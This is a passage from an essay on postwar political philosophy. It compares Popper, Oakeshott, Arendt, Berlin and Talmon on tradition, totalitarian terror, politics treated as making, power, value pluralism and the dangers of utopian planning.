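Popper read *Rationalism in Politics* soon after it appeared and saw that it was relevant to *The Open Society*. In 1948 he sent Oakeshott a copy of his lecture *Utopia and Violence*. Oakeshott wrote back at some length, and Popper replied.

Oakeshott granted in a letter that reason has a place in politics, and said he objected only to the doctrine that nothing else does. He thought reason should criticise people's habits and keep them from turning into superstition, but could not replace them. The letter is hard to reconcile with Popper's complaint that conservatives such as Oakeshott accept tradition uncritically.

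Popper gave his speech "Towards a Rational Theory of Tradition" in Oxford on 26 July 1948 to the Rationalist Press Association, a society of freethinkers. He said that he largely disagreed with Oakeshott's criticisms of rationalism, but conceded that the attack was powerful and that rationalists had published no adequate answer. He then offered the beginnings of an answer, arguing that people need traditions because they need to know roughly what to expect from each other, and that science itself depends on an inherited habit of arguing about theories. The speech is in the Hoover Institution's *Popper (Sir Karl R.) papers, 1928-1995*.

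These concessions narrowed the disagreement. Popper thought we could examine any particular tradition and decide whether to keep it, though never all of them at once, and he distrusted theories that nobody had tested. Oakeshott distrusted putting political knowledge into words, because he thought the words always left something out, and a test can only check what someone has stated.

The Catering Wages Act of 1943, also on Oakeshott's list, illustrates the difference. It provided for minimum wages in hotels and restaurants. Popper would check pay and employment after a year or two and amend the Act if the results were bad. On Oakeshott's view, the figures would not show any loss that nobody had thought to measure. Suppose, to take an invented case, that hotel kitchens customarily took on untrained boys at very low pay and slowly made cooks of them. The Act might end this custom without anyone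 intending it.

Popper's theory of democracy contains a good answer to Oakeshott, though Popper didn't put it this way. People can complain without being able to put what they know into words. A head cook can say that the kitchen no longer works, and a voter can vote against the government, without having a theory of catering. Elections and a free press therefore bring some practical knowledge into politics without anyone writing it down. They work less well when people notice that a skill is lost only after everyone who had it has retired.

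Oakeshott and Popper gave similar practical advice, and Popper could have accepted nearly all of what Oakeshott recommended in "On Being Conservative." Oakeshott put the burden of proof on the innovator, preferred fixing specific defects to schemes of general improvement, and wanted change slow enough for people to observe the consequences and adjust.

### Traditions that exclude people

Many traditions have been cruel, and Oakeshott's argument seems to protect them too. Pitkin points out that making a slave society's tradition more coherent would only make the oppression of its slaves more systematic. Oakeshott had noticed that people new to politics want written guides, as a new ruler might want Machiavelli's *Prince*, and he took this as a sign of their inexperience. Pitkin replies that newcomers need principles because the tradition has given them no place. She also asks what Oakeshott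 would advise a colony whose borders were drawn without regard to the older tribal ones, since it has no shared tradition to consult about independence.

Appenzell Innerrhoden, a Swiss canton whose citizens vote by show of hands in an open-air assembly, has one of the oldest living political traditions in Europe. In April 1990 its men again refused to let women vote in cantonal affairs. Switzerland's highest court overruled them that November by applying the equal-rights article of the federal constitution. The local tradition had not failed by its own standards, and the women won because they could appeal to a written principle from outside it.

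Written principles don't always change what people do. India's constitution of 1950 abolished untouchability, the shunning of people from the lowest castes. B. R. Ambedkar, who chaired the drafting committee, came from one of those castes. In a national survey in 2011–12, about a quarter of households still admitted to practising untouchability. Oakeshott would have expected this gap between law and habit. But the constitution gave the victims a claim they could take to court, which custom had never given them.

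### Oakeshott's reply

"On Being Conservative" contains part of an answer. Oakeshott described conservatism as a disposition to enjoy what is available, and denied that it involves worshipping the past. According to the excerpts in *Oakeshott on Being a Conservative*, he also conceded that this disposition will be weak or absent where the present offers little to enjoy, so his view doesn't require slaves to cherish their inheritance. But the same society can be enjoyable for its landowners and miserable for its labourers, and Oakeshott gives no method for deciding whose experience should count.

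His other answer was that a tradition contains the means of its own reform. He called politics the pursuit of "intimations", by which he meant that a society's arrangements never fit together perfectly and hint at changes that would make them fit better. VoegelinView's *Disposition, Not Ideology* compares this to English common law, in which judges decide new cases by working out what earlier decisions imply. In the 1951 lecture Oakeshott gave the example of votes for women. By the early twentieth century British women could own property and vote in local elections. He thought the only cogent reason for giving them the parliamentary vote was that society already treated them as citizens in most other important respects. He considered arguments from natural right or justice either irrelevant or disguised versions of this one.

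Many reformers have persuaded people this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Oakeshott* (2016) compares his view with Michael Walzer's view that effective critics use a community's own standards against it. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, did this in 1852 when he held white Americans to their Declaration of Independence. But the Declaration is an abstract statement of universal rights, and Chronicles' *Against Rationalistic Politics* notes that Oakeshott counted the philosophy of the American Revolution as Rationalism. If Douglass was pursuing an intimation of the American tradition, Rationalists had put it there, and it was easier for an outsider to use because they had written it down.

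Oakeshott's example is also hard to reconcile with his earlier essay. In 1947 he had listed votes for women among the products of Rationalism, but in 1951 he used the same reform to show how a tradition corrects itself. He may have meant only that the campaigners gave the wrong reasons. Even so, his theory would have given a voter in 1910 little help in deciding whether to support them, because the British tradition included both women's property rights and centuries of excluding women from Parliament.

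Fuller (2023) recalls that critics seized on the phrase "pursuit of intimations". When Oakeshott republished the lecture in 1962, he added an appendix asking whether they wanted a mistake-proof way of deciding what to do, which no other activity has. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants a formula for politics, but Popper had never asked for one. He wanted to know how a society would find out that it had made a mistake. Oakeshott liked to compare politics to a conversation, but the women who could best explain what was wrong with excluding them had no vote to make others listen.

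## Arendt on terror and on politics treated as making, 1951–1963

While Popper and Oakeshott explained why a planned society would go wrong, Hannah Arendt asked why governments went on killing after they had silenced their opponents. An ordinary tyrant uses terror to frighten his enemies and can ease it once they give up. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), Arendt argued that Nazi and Soviet terror became total only after the opposition had gone. Soviet history bears out the timing, since Stalin had no organised rivals left when the Great Terror began in 1937.

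### Two explanations of total terror

Arendt explained this in two ways, several years apart, and later editions of the book print both. Tsao (2002) separates them in *The Three Phases of Arendt's Theory of Totalitarianism*. In the 1951 version, a totalitarian movement draws its mass following from isolated people who belong to no settled class or interest group and cannot bear a world full of accidents. It offers them a story in which a hidden conspiracy causes everything. The Nazis blamed the Jews, and Stalin's party blamed Trotskyites and a changing list of others. Once the movement has won, the story is hard to believe without enemies, so the police must find new ones. Arendt compared the ruler to a man who keeps insulting another until everyone knows they are enemies, so that he can kill the other man and call it self-defence.

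The police then punish people for crimes they might have committed, and finally choose victims at random. Arendt thought the concentration camps served as laboratories for this last stage. The guards took away prisoners' legal rights, then their power to make moral choices, and then their individuality, to see whether they could reduce a human being to a bundle of predictable reactions.

Tsao stresses that the fictions in the 1951 edition concern present conspiracies, not a future ideal society. Arendt dismissed the idea that Stalin was pursuing a decent collective goal by misguided means. The edition therefore gives little support to the claim that pursuing perfect ends leads to terror.

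Arendt's second explanation came closer to that claim. *Ideology and Terror*, a 1953 essay that she later added to the book, argued that totalitarian rulers believe they are carrying out a law of nature or of history. Ordinary laws work like fences, marking what people may not do and leaving them space to move. A supposed law of history means that some classes will die out, and a supposed law of nature means that some races are unfit to live. The rulers speed up the process by killing members of those groups, regardless of what they have done. Arendt described the goal as "the fabrication of mankind", with living people as the material. The work can never be finished, because rulers who ran out of dying classes would have to find new ones or admit that history had stopped.

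Ideology, in her account, is the logic of a single idea. The believer starts from one premise, deduces everything else from it, and lets no experience interrupt. Anyone who agreed that some classes were dying and then shrank from killing their members looked like a fool or a coward. Arendt used the same logic to explain why loyal Communists confessed to crimes they had not committed:

1. History is a struggle between classes, and the Party leads it.
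2. The Party is therefore always right about what history requires.
3. History now requires the Party to punish certain crimes, and for that it needs criminals.
4. A member who refuses to confess obstructs the Party and so becomes its real enemy.

Someone who had built his life on the first premise could refuse to confess only by admitting that he had wasted his life. This may explain some famous confessions by old Bolsheviks. It can't explain most confessions, because the police beat their prisoners, and the Polish and German labourers they arrested had usually never devoted their lives to the Party.

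Popper thought planners fail to learn because they silence their critics. The ideologist Arendt describes would learn nothing even if critics spoke freely, because he would treat whatever they said as further proof of his theory.

The historical record supports Arendt's account of who was killed better than her account of how long the killing had to last. Most victims of the Great Terror did belong to condemned categories of people. But Stalin called off the mass operations in November 1938 while he was still in power and the ideology was unchanged, so the ideology that helped determine whom to kill did not require the killing to continue. Arendt herself wrote in a 1966 preface that the Soviet Union had ceased to be totalitarian in the strict sense after Stalin's death.

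Robin (2013), in *The History of Fear, Part 4*, calls *Origins* problematic, though he thinks it became the definitive statement of Cold War social thought. He prefers *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), in which Arendt overhauled her theory. The book reports on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the killing centres, and presents him as a thoughtless careerist without deep convictions. The historian Bettina Stangneth later studied what Eichmann wrote and said while hiding in Argentina and found that he was a committed Nazi, which fits Arendt's earlier emphasis on ideology better than her 1963 portrait of him.

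### Labour, work and action

*Origins* discussed the sources of Nazi racism at length but said almost nothing about the Marxist background to Stalin's rule. Arendt began a study to fill this gap but never finished it. Many of its ideas went into her next major book, *The Human Condition* (Arendt, 1958), where she argued that Marx, like most political thinkers before him, had confused politics with other human activities.

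Arendt distinguished three kinds of human activity. Labour keeps our bodies alive, and we use up its results almost at once, so a cook who has made dinner today must make it again tomorrow. Work produces lasting things such as tables and houses, and it ends when the thing is finished. Action is what people do directly with one another, in words and deeds, when they start something new.

The bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama, is a good example of what Arendt meant by action, though the example is not hers. In December 1955 Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat to a white passenger. Local organisers called for a boycott, and most of the city's Black residents stayed off the buses for over a year. Arendt calls action plural because it needs other people. If nobody had joined in, Parks's refusal would have led to little more than a small fine.

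Action is also unpredictable. Neither Parks nor the bus company could have worked out the result in advance, because everyone who responded was making a new decision too. Arendt thought that even a computer able to derive all the logical consequences of an act couldn't foretell the story that would follow, since the story's meaning appears only when it is over. Action is irreversible as well, because even if the city had dropped the charge against Parks the next morning, it could not have restored the situation of the day before.

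This is a problem for Popper's method. He wanted governments to repeal reforms that fail, but a simple tally of gains and losses assumes that repeal restores the conditions that existed before the reform. People who have lived under a reform for three years have moved house, formed associations and learned what they can get by protesting. Repeal is therefore a further act with its own consequences. It is still worth having because it can at least stop the original harm from growing.

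Arendt's own remedies were forgiveness and the making of promises. Forgiveness addresses the irreversibility of action by releasing people from the chain of revenge that would otherwise follow a deed, and by allowing someone who didn't know what he was doing to act again. Her political examples were the Roman custom of sparing the defeated and a head of state's right to commute a death sentence. She excluded the worst crimes, arguing that people cannot forgive what they cannot punish.

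Promises are Arendt's remedy for unpredictability. A treaty or contract makes a few things certain in a future that is otherwise open. Arendt warned that promises lose their force when people use them to map out the whole future, which is what a blueprint does. Both remedies, forgiveness and promising, work only among people who can answer one another. Forgiveness does not remove lead from a child's blood, and nobody can make a binding promise to people who will be born in a hundred years.

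### From Plato's craftsman to the omelette

Arendt thought people had always wanted to escape the risks of action, and that philosophers had repeatedly offered them the same escape by treating politics as a craft. A carpenter pictures a table, chooses wood and tools, and works until the table matches the picture. He can do this alone, with material that has no will of its own, and if the table turns out badly he can break it up and start again.

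Arendt argued that Plato brought this way of thinking into politics. Greek had one verb for beginning or leading an action, *archein*, and another for carrying it through, *prattein*. In Homer, a leader begins an enterprise and needs free companions to complete it. Plato separated the two in the *Statesman*, so that the ruler knows what to do and leaves the doing to his subjects, who don't need to know why. His model was the Greek household, where a master gave orders to slaves. In the *Republic* he strengthened the case by comparing ruling to craft. The philosopher-king looks to the idea of the good as a carpenter looks to the idea of a bed, and makes his city as a sculptor makes a statue.

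Making always involves violence against the material, since a wooden table requires killing a tree. The finished table justifies cutting the wood, and a maker can undo a failure only by destroying it. A ruler who treats people as material in this way has an excuse for killing at every stage. In her introduction to *The Human Condition*, Margaret Canovan cites Mussolini's praise of Lenin as an artist who had worked in men as others work in marble or metal.

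The saying that you can't make an omelette without breaking eggs is a popular version of the idea that political ends justify violent means. Arendt sided with the victims in the title of her 1951 essay "The Eggs Speak Up". In *The Human Condition* she argued that forbidding some means isn't enough, because an end is by definition what justifies the means. She thought that people who discuss politics in terms of ends and means will sooner or later accept any means that works.

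Arendt's claim that thinking in terms of means and ends leads people to accept any means goes too far. A builder who wants to finish a house doesn't conclude that he may steal the bricks, and most people pursue their ends within limits every day. Arendt replied that such limits presuppose a moral system that we can no longer take for granted. But then thinking about means and ends is dangerous only when that morality is lost. The proverb about breaking eggs to make an omelette has a different fault, which is that it compares people to things that can't object. A planner who regards people as material has no reason to consult them, so he never hears the objections that might have stopped him.

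Arendt's historical account is open to doubt as well. She conceded that utopian schemes had played no noticeable role in history and had quickly collapsed when people tried them. She also thought that nobody before the modern age had glorified violence for its own sake, because philosophers ranked contemplation above making and treated violence only as a means. By her own account, then, Plato's influence can't explain modern terror without the later belief that human beings make history.

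Arendt's objection to treating politics as making also applies to Popper, who blamed Plato as she did but called his own method engineering. Cornelissen notes that Popper described political life as a field of problems about "the power of man over man". For Arendt, that describes a household with slaves, not political life. Popper could answer that his engineer, unlike a carpenter, has to face an election.

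### Power and violence

Arendt used "power" to mean what people have when they act together, whereas most writers use it to mean some people's ability to make others obey. Power in her sense appears when people gather and vanishes when they disperse, so a government can't store it for an emergency as it can store weapons. In *On Violence* (1970) she described the extreme of power as all against one, and the extreme of violence as one against all.

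Arendt's view explains some events that a count of weapons would not. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The East German government had armed forces ready, but they stood aside, and within a month the Berlin Wall was open. In Beijing that June, soldiers had shot protesters and ended a larger movement. Her theory allows for both outcomes, because she held that violence can destroy power but can never replace it. This makes the theory hard to test. If a regime survives for decades after a massacre, a defender of the theory can always say that enough officials and citizens must have cooperated with the regime.

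Arendt also accepted that a small, well-organised group can rule a large empire almost indefinitely. Its members have power in her sense because they act together, while everyone else lives under concentrated power in the usual sense. The officers who filled Stalin's arrest quotas, for example, cooperated very effectively. So acting together deserves praise only when the people it affects can join in or refuse.

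Arendt's claim that dividing power can increase it is more useful. One person's strength is indivisible, she argued, but institutions that check each other may be able to do more than a single ruler could. In *On Revolution* (1963) she credited the American founders with this discovery, because the Constitution of 1787 created a much stronger union while dividing its powers among several bodies. England is a clear case from a century earlier. Kings who could refuse to repay their debts had trouble borrowing. After the revolution of 1688 gave Parliament control over finance, lenders trusted the government more, and its debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years. Douglass North and Barry Weingast made this case famous in 1989.

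Arendt added that the checks must not end in stalemate. In eighteenth-century Poland a single deputy could veto the business of an entire parliament. The state could hardly raise an army, and its neighbours divided the country among themselves.

Moyn counts Arendt among the Cold War liberals, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hannah Arendt* says she does not fit liberalism, conservatism or socialism. The liberals mainly wanted to protect people from power, while she wanted more people to have it. By most liberal standards, a citizen is free if good laws leave him in peace, but for Arendt he is free only when he takes part in public life. Hiruta (2016), in *An ‘Anti-utopian Age’?*, argues that theoretical differences of this kind lay behind the mutual dislike between her and Berlin. He also argues that she was not simply anti-utopian, because she idealized the American republic.

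Arendt objected even to benevolent tyrants. Peisistratus ruled Athens so gently that people later compared his time to a golden age, and Periander of Corinth tried to abolish slavery. Arendt thought such rulers governed too well, because their subjects went back to private business and lost the ability to act together, which weakened the city in the long run. This is a reason to fear unchecked power even when it never leads to terror. But a slave in Corinth might reasonably have preferred Periander to a free assembly of slave owners.

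### Whether poverty belongs in politics

In *On Revolution* Arendt argued that the French Revolution turned to terror after the hungry poor of Paris entered politics. In her account, the hungry had no time for argument, and leaders who felt boundless pity for them thought this pity entitled them to ignore the law. She thought the Americans could found lasting institutions because they did not face mass destitution, though she acknowledged that slavery had kept great misery out of sight. She concluded that trying to end poverty by political means was futile and dangerous, and hoped that technology would end it instead.

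Many readers have found this indefensible. Jürgen Habermas objected in 1977 that no modern state could leave social problems alone. Hanna Pitkin, who had criticised Oakeshott for neglecting people whom tradition excludes, asked in 1981 what Arendt's citizens would talk about all day if they could not discuss economic justice.

The Soviet famine shows how badly Arendt's exclusion of economic questions from politics can work. Officials treated the grain quotas as a matter of planning, but the quotas were deeply political for the people who grew the grain, and the Ukrainian party committees that objected were engaged in what Arendt called action. Leaving economic questions to administrators also restores the arrangement she criticised in Plato, where some people know and give orders while others carry them out.

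At a conference in Toronto in 1972, critics asked Arendt for a social problem that was not also political. She chose housing. Everyone should have a decent home, she said, and that needed no debate, but whether to integrate neighbourhoods racially was a political question. Her distinction between the social and the political is useful for technical questions, such as how strong a beam must be. It doesn't cover how many homes to build or who should pay for them, which people of good will disagree about.

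Arendt had drawn the line between the social and the political in the wrong place before. In a 1959 essay she criticised the federal government for forcing schools in the American South to desegregate, partly because she regarded choosing whom to associate with as a social matter. The novelist Ralph Ellison replied that she had not understood what Black parents were doing when they sent their children past hostile crowds, and in 1965 she wrote to him that he was right.

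*The Human Condition* contains material for a better position. Arendt wrote that most speech and action concerns people's practical interests in the world they share. She admired the European labour movement because its members defended their economic interests and also fought a full political battle, in which they spoke as citizens. On this reading, she opposed treating people as mouths to feed. She cited Aristotle's remark that benefactors love those they have helped more than they are loved in return, as a poet loves his poems. She thought a benefactor who sees the other person's life as his own product spoils their relationship. A welfare office can make the same mistake, and the remedy is to give claimants a vote and a right of appeal. This reading preserves much of her argument, but it requires abandoning the boundary between social and political questions.

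### Whether founders can avoid making

If making is dangerous in politics, founding a state seems dangerous too, because somebody has to draft its laws. The Greeks, as Arendt described them, saw lawmaking as a craft, like building the city wall. A city could hire a lawgiver from abroad because his job ended before politics began. She preferred the Romans, who treated the founding of their city and its laws as the greatest political act. She thought founders could act without imposing a design if they bound themselves to one another by promises for a limited purpose and left the rest of the future open.

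The American Constitution came about in both ways. In 1787 a few dozen delegates drafted the text behind closed doors in Philadelphia, much as an architect produces a drawing. Elected state conventions then argued over it for months. Several ratified it while asking for changes, and most of the changes that followed became the Bill of Rights. Enslaved people had no say at either stage, so for them the Constitution was not a promise.

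Japan is a harder case for Arendt. In February 1946 the staff of the American occupation drafted a Japanese constitution in about a week. Japan's parliament debated the text and altered parts of it, but a defeated nation could hardly have refused the main design. By Arendt's standard this was very close to making. Yet the Japanese kept the constitution unamended for more than 75 years, and many campaigned against changing it. Unlike Plato's plan for a city, it guaranteed free speech and elections, so people who had not designed it could argue about it and vote for politicians who promised to amend it.

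## Berlin on conflicting values and the idea of a final harmony, 1950–1988

Popper, Oakeshott and Arendt thought planners learned too little, trusted rules too much or treated people as material. Isaiah Berlin thought that a planner without these faults would still fail, because a perfect society would have to combine good things that conflict with one another. He returned to this argument for nearly forty years.

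In "Political Ideas in the Twentieth Century", a 1950 essay in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*, Berlin wrote that nineteenth-century liberals and socialists disagreed bitterly about how people should live, but agreed that the question was real and that argument might settle it. He thought that twentieth-century rulers had found a different way to deal with such questions, by changing people until they stopped asking them. A citizen who wonders whether the state may imprison his neighbour needs no answer if schooling and propaganda can rid him of the worry.

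Berlin traced the new attitude to a congress of Russian Marxists in 1903. A delegate asked whether the strict central authority that Lenin's supporters wanted was compatible with basic liberties such as the inviolability of the person. Georgi Plekhanov, the movement's senior theorist, replied that the safety of the revolution was the supreme law. Berlin saw a milder form of the attitude in Western officials who treated discontent as a kind of illness. But he wasn't hostile to active government, and in the same essay he praised Roosevelt's New Deal as a compromise between individual liberty and economic security.

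### Three assumptions behind utopias

In "The Decline of Utopian Ideas in the West", a lecture he gave in Japan in 1978, Berlin listed three assumptions that he found in nearly all Western utopias:

1. Every real question has one true answer, and all other answers are false.
2. People can find the true answers, at least in principle.
3. The true answers fit together in one harmonious whole.

According to this view, called monism, the question of how to live is like a jigsaw puzzle, which has a solution even if nobody has finished it. Plato, the medieval Church and the scientists of the Enlightenment disagreed about how to find the answers, but they all expected the answers to fit together.

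Berlin mainly attacked the assumption that the true answers to moral questions are compatible. His own view, value pluralism, is that there are many real human values, that they can conflict, and that no common measure settles every conflict. He credited Machiavelli with the first serious challenge to monism. Machiavelli admired the courage and ambition that had made the Roman republic strong, and he saw that a ruler could not combine them with Christian humility. Berlin also drew on Giambattista Vico, an eighteenth-century Neapolitan who argued that Homer's poems could only have come from a cruel and warlike society, so a gentler age could not produce such poetry.

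In "The Pursuit of the Ideal", a lecture he gave in Turin in 1988, Berlin argued that a society containing every good thing is incoherent as well as unattainable. For example, a judge who does justice by giving an offender exactly the sentence he deserves can't also show him mercy by giving him less, and no amount of money or knowledge would let the judge do both.

Berlin denied that this made him a relativist. A relativist thinks that values are like a preference for coffee over champagne, and that there is nothing more to say about them. Berlin thought that mercy and justice are both genuinely good, and that we can understand why people in other societies lived for ideals we don't share. Both lectures appear in *The Crooked Timber of Humanity* (1990), whose title comes from Kant's remark that nobody ever made anything straight out of such timber. The New York Review of Books described utopia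 as the common theme of the book's first four essays.

### Conflict without a common measure

Values can conflict merely because something is scarce. A hospital with one dialysis machine and two patients has to choose which patient to treat, but the conflict ends when it buys another machine. Values are incompatible when nobody could fully realise both even with unlimited resources. For example, parents' freedom to give their children every advantage is incompatible with an equal start for all children.

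Incommensurability is a stronger claim than either. The political theorist George Crowder notes that a monist can accept that values conflict and still believe that one correct formula resolves every case. A utilitarian, for example, would convert justice and mercy into amounts of happiness and choose the larger total. Berlin thought that no such formula exists. In *Pluralism and Liberalism* (Berlin and Williams, 1994), he and the philosopher Bernard Williams explained that this excludes both a common unit for measuring values and any general priority rule, such as one that always puts justice before loyalty.

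Take three invented societies, which we score from 0 to 10 on liberty and on equality:

| Society | Liberty | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

C is worse than B on both values. A has more liberty than B but less equality, so the scores alone don't rank A against B. A monist could rank them by giving liberty a share *w* of the total weight and equality the rest. A's total is then 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 5*w*, and B's is 5*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6 − *w*. A ranks higher if *w* is more than one half, and B if it is less. Pluralists deny that any value of *w* is correct. But C's total is always 4 and B's is never less than 5, so C ranks below B under every weighting. Pluralists can therefore deny that there is a single best society and still say that some societies are worse than others.

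Such clear verdicts become rarer as we add values. If two societies' scores on ten values were independent, one society would be worse on all ten in only 1 of 512 pairs. Real scores aren't independent, because terror lowers many of them at once, but most bad governments do some good, as Stalin's did by teaching millions of people to read. A pluralist who wants to condemn such a government needs more than a comparison of scores.

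Berlin therefore also relied on a minimum set of rules, which he thought people had accepted so widely and for so long that keeping them was part of what we mean by being a normal human being. A government breaks these rules when it tortures people, convicts them without trial or orders children to denounce their parents. Under these rules, a society with no liberty would be unacceptable even if it had perfect equality.

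### Negative and positive liberty

Berlin gave his best-known account of these ideas in his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford. According to the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library, readers have argued about it more than about anything else he wrote. *Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin, 1969) separates the question of how far others interfere with a person, which concerns negative liberty, from the question of who governs him, which concerns positive liberty, or being one's own master. The questions are separate because a tolerant despot might interfere with his subjects very little, while an elected assembly might regulate its citizens' religion and reading.

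Berlin applied the distinction to poverty. On his definition, a man too poor to buy bread lacks liberty only if other people's arrangements keep him poor. Berlin agreed that an Egyptian peasant may need clothes and medicine more than liberty, and he was willing to give up some liberty to relieve misery. He insisted only that people call this a sacrifice of liberty for something else. The new liberals had said instead that pensions and shorter hours made people freer.

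Berlin thought that positive liberty, a reasonable ideal in itself, could become an excuse for tyranny. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. I am free when I am my own master.
2. My passions can enslave me, so my real self is the rational part of me that ought to control them.
3. My real self wants whatever is truly good for me, whether I know it or not.
4. Someone wiser than I am knows what that is.
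5. So when this person forces me to do it, I am obeying my real self and am still free.

People may also come to see the real self as a nation, a class or a church, whose leaders then speak for all its members.

Berlin accepted that we may sometimes coerce people for their own good, but he objected to the claim that they have therefore chosen it. Suppose a doctor locks up a heavy drinker for a month to stop him drinking. The doctor can admit that this takes away the man's freedom and say that it is worth it. The man can then disagree, and a court can weigh his loss. But if the doctor says that the man's real self wants to be there, then on this view the man has lost nothing, and his protests only show how ill he is. A ruler who claims to speak for everyone's real self can likewise count people who complain as supporters.

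Berlin made the historical claim that rulers had found positive liberty easier to abuse than negative liberty, which does not show that positive liberty must end in tyranny. He admitted that a tyrant could abuse negative liberty in the same way, by declaring that only the real self deserves to be left alone. He called T. H. Green, who held a positive view of freedom, a genuine liberal, and he thought the wish for self-government inspired the most powerful and just public movements of his own time. In his introduction to the 1969 reprint, he added that unrestrained capitalism had a bloodstained record too.

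The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* compares negative liberty to the number of doors open to a person. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor replied to Berlin in 1979 that we can't count the doors without judging which ones matter. Communist Albania had banned religion but had very few traffic lights, so a simple count of forbidden acts might have ranked it as freer than Britain. Berlin had already accepted in a footnote that some doors matter more than others. Measuring even negative liberty therefore requires some view of what people need, but it doesn't require pretending that people have chosen what they are resisting.

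Berlin's argument about power came from Benjamin Constant, a French liberal who had lived through the Revolution. For Constant, the important question was how much authority anyone should have. He thought a revolution that transfers unlimited authority from a king to the people only changes who holds it, and that it is too much for anyone to hold. Elections let citizens remove their rulers, but they don't protect a minority that most voters want to crush, so Berlin also wanted limits that no government could cross, however popular.

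### Talmon's totalitarian democracy

Jacob Talmon, an Israeli historian and friend of Berlin's, had already described how a whole democratic movement could make the mistake about the real self. According to Dubnov's *Priest or Jester?* (2008), he grew up among Polish Jews whom he remembered as caught between "two Messianic flames", world revolution and Zionism. His *The Origins of Totalitarian Democracy* (1952) appeared soon after Arendt's *Origins*. Unlike her, he looked for the sources of totalitarianism in eighteenth-century democratic ideas.

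Talmon argued that two kinds of democracy came out of that century and that both valued liberty. In his introduction, reproduced on the web page *Teoría política*, he wrote that liberal democrats treat politics as trial and error and leave much of life outside it. Totalitarian democrats, he wrote, believe that politics has a single truth and that history is driving everyone toward a perfect, harmonious order. For them, liberty means taking part in the pursuit of that order.

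Talmon blamed Jean-Jacques Rousseau above all. Rousseau taught that the general will, which aims at the common good, is always right. An outvoted citizen has therefore misjudged it, and if he disobeys, the others may force him "to be free". Robespierre's party, the Jacobins, wrote a constitution in 1793 that gave nearly all men the vote. They held a referendum on it and then postponed it until the end of the war, while revolutionary courts sent thousands of people to the guillotine.

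In his Commentary review, "Two Varieties of Democracy" (1952), Irving Kristol objected that Talmon had mistaken an ideology for a fact. Talmon called the Jacobin regime a dictatorship of the popular masses even though he had shown that the elections of 1793 were rigged. Kristol was right that a regime that rigs elections isn't a kind of democracy, even if it calls itself one.

It is also hard to know how much Rousseau's ideas caused. France in 1793 was fighting most of its neighbours as well as rebels at home, and frightened governments have killed people without being influenced by philosophy. Talmon showed that revolutionaries could use democratic language to excuse terror, but it is much harder to show that they would have behaved better without that language. The same doubt applies to Berlin, who also told the history of tyranny largely through books. Even so, Dubnov notes that almost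 all the classic postwar studies of totalitarianism had to take account of Talmon.

### Whether the search for harmony has to kill

In the 1958 lecture Berlin said that "the slaughter of individuals on the altars of the great historical ideals" was due more than anything else to the belief in a final solution in which all good things are compatible. If that solution would make everyone happy for ever, its value is practically unlimited, and even a small chance of reaching it seems worth any number of deaths. In 1988 Berlin returned to the point using the proverb that you can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, which Arendt had also attacked, and added the nineteenth-century Russian exile Alexander Herzen's thought that people go on breaking the eggs but nobody ever sees the omelette.

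But an impossible goal is not necessarily dangerous. For about two thousand years, people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that this is impossible, and the attempts had done little harm. People who seek a perfect society become murderous only if they also believe that killing will bring it closer and that they are entitled to kill, and if nobody can stop them. Many monists have rejected those beliefs about killing. Quakers, for example, traditionally hold that there is one divine truth and that it forbids them to fight.

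Giving up monism doesn't prevent murder. Berlin traced fascism partly to German Romantics who had rejected universal truths and thought that each person or nation creates its own values. A nation that recognises no standard beyond its own will can attack its neighbours without any promise of universal harmony.

A utopian can also easily answer Berlin's logical objection by dropping the word "perfect". A society that scored 9 on liberty and 9 on equality would be better than A, B and C on both values, and pluralism does not rule it out. Someone who expected such a society to last for thousands of years could still reason that it was worth a great many deaths. But pluralism does remove the assurance that the new society will compensate everyone. If justice and mercy really conflict, some people will lose something even there, and they will need ways to object.

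Berlin's practical advice was fairly modest. In 1988 he said that the first public obligation is to avoid extremes of suffering, which is close to Popper's view, and that governments should trade values off against each other case by case. He thought desperate situations might call for a revolution or a war, but that those who start one must remember that they may be mistaken. He conceded that young idealists would find this a little dull.

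### Whether pluralism leads to liberalism

Near the end of the 1958 lecture, Berlin wrote that pluralism "entails" a measure of negative liberty. His reason was that people who have to choose between ultimate values, without a formula for doing so, will care a great deal about being free to choose. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a king could fully accept that values such as liberty and equality conflict and still make all the choices between them himself.

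Crowder attacked the connection between pluralism and liberalism in a 1994 article. He examined several values that might link the two, including tolerance, diversity and personal autonomy, and concluded that none did. He argued that liberty is only one value among many for a pluralist, who can therefore always ask why we shouldn't take the illiberal option. He also thought that when incommensurable values conflict, our reasons are not enough to settle the choice.

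Berlin and Williams replied that Crowder had confused the claim that no value wins in every conflict, which pluralists accept, with the claim that reason can't guide us in any particular conflict, which they don't. Suppose a woman discovers that her brother has been stealing from his employer. Most people would agree that she needn't report him for taking a few stamps, because loyalty matters more, but would say that justice matters more if he emptied the pension fund. We can discuss such cases sensibly without a rule that ranks loyalty and justice, and we would probably disagree about the rule at least as much as about the cases. Similarly, the scores of societies A and B don't rank them, but people who knew a particular country's circumstances might still have good reasons to prefer one.

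They also pointed out that anyone, including a liberal, can ask why we shouldn't take the illiberal option. To answer, a pluralist need only show that liberty has a stronger claim in the actual circumstances than whatever its opponents offer. They thought history would settle this better than logic, because liberalism's actual enemies usually offered "brutal and fraudulent simplifications".

The reply defeats the charge that pluralism reduces politics to taste, but it doesn't show that pluralism entails liberalism. Berlin had already stopped claiming that it does: in conversations with the Iranian philosopher Ramin Jahanbegloo, published in 1991, he said he believed in both but that they were not logically connected. *Does Value Pluralism Entail Liberalism?* (2010) reports general agreement that Berlin's attempts to derive liberalism from pluralism fail, though others have tried to repair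 them.

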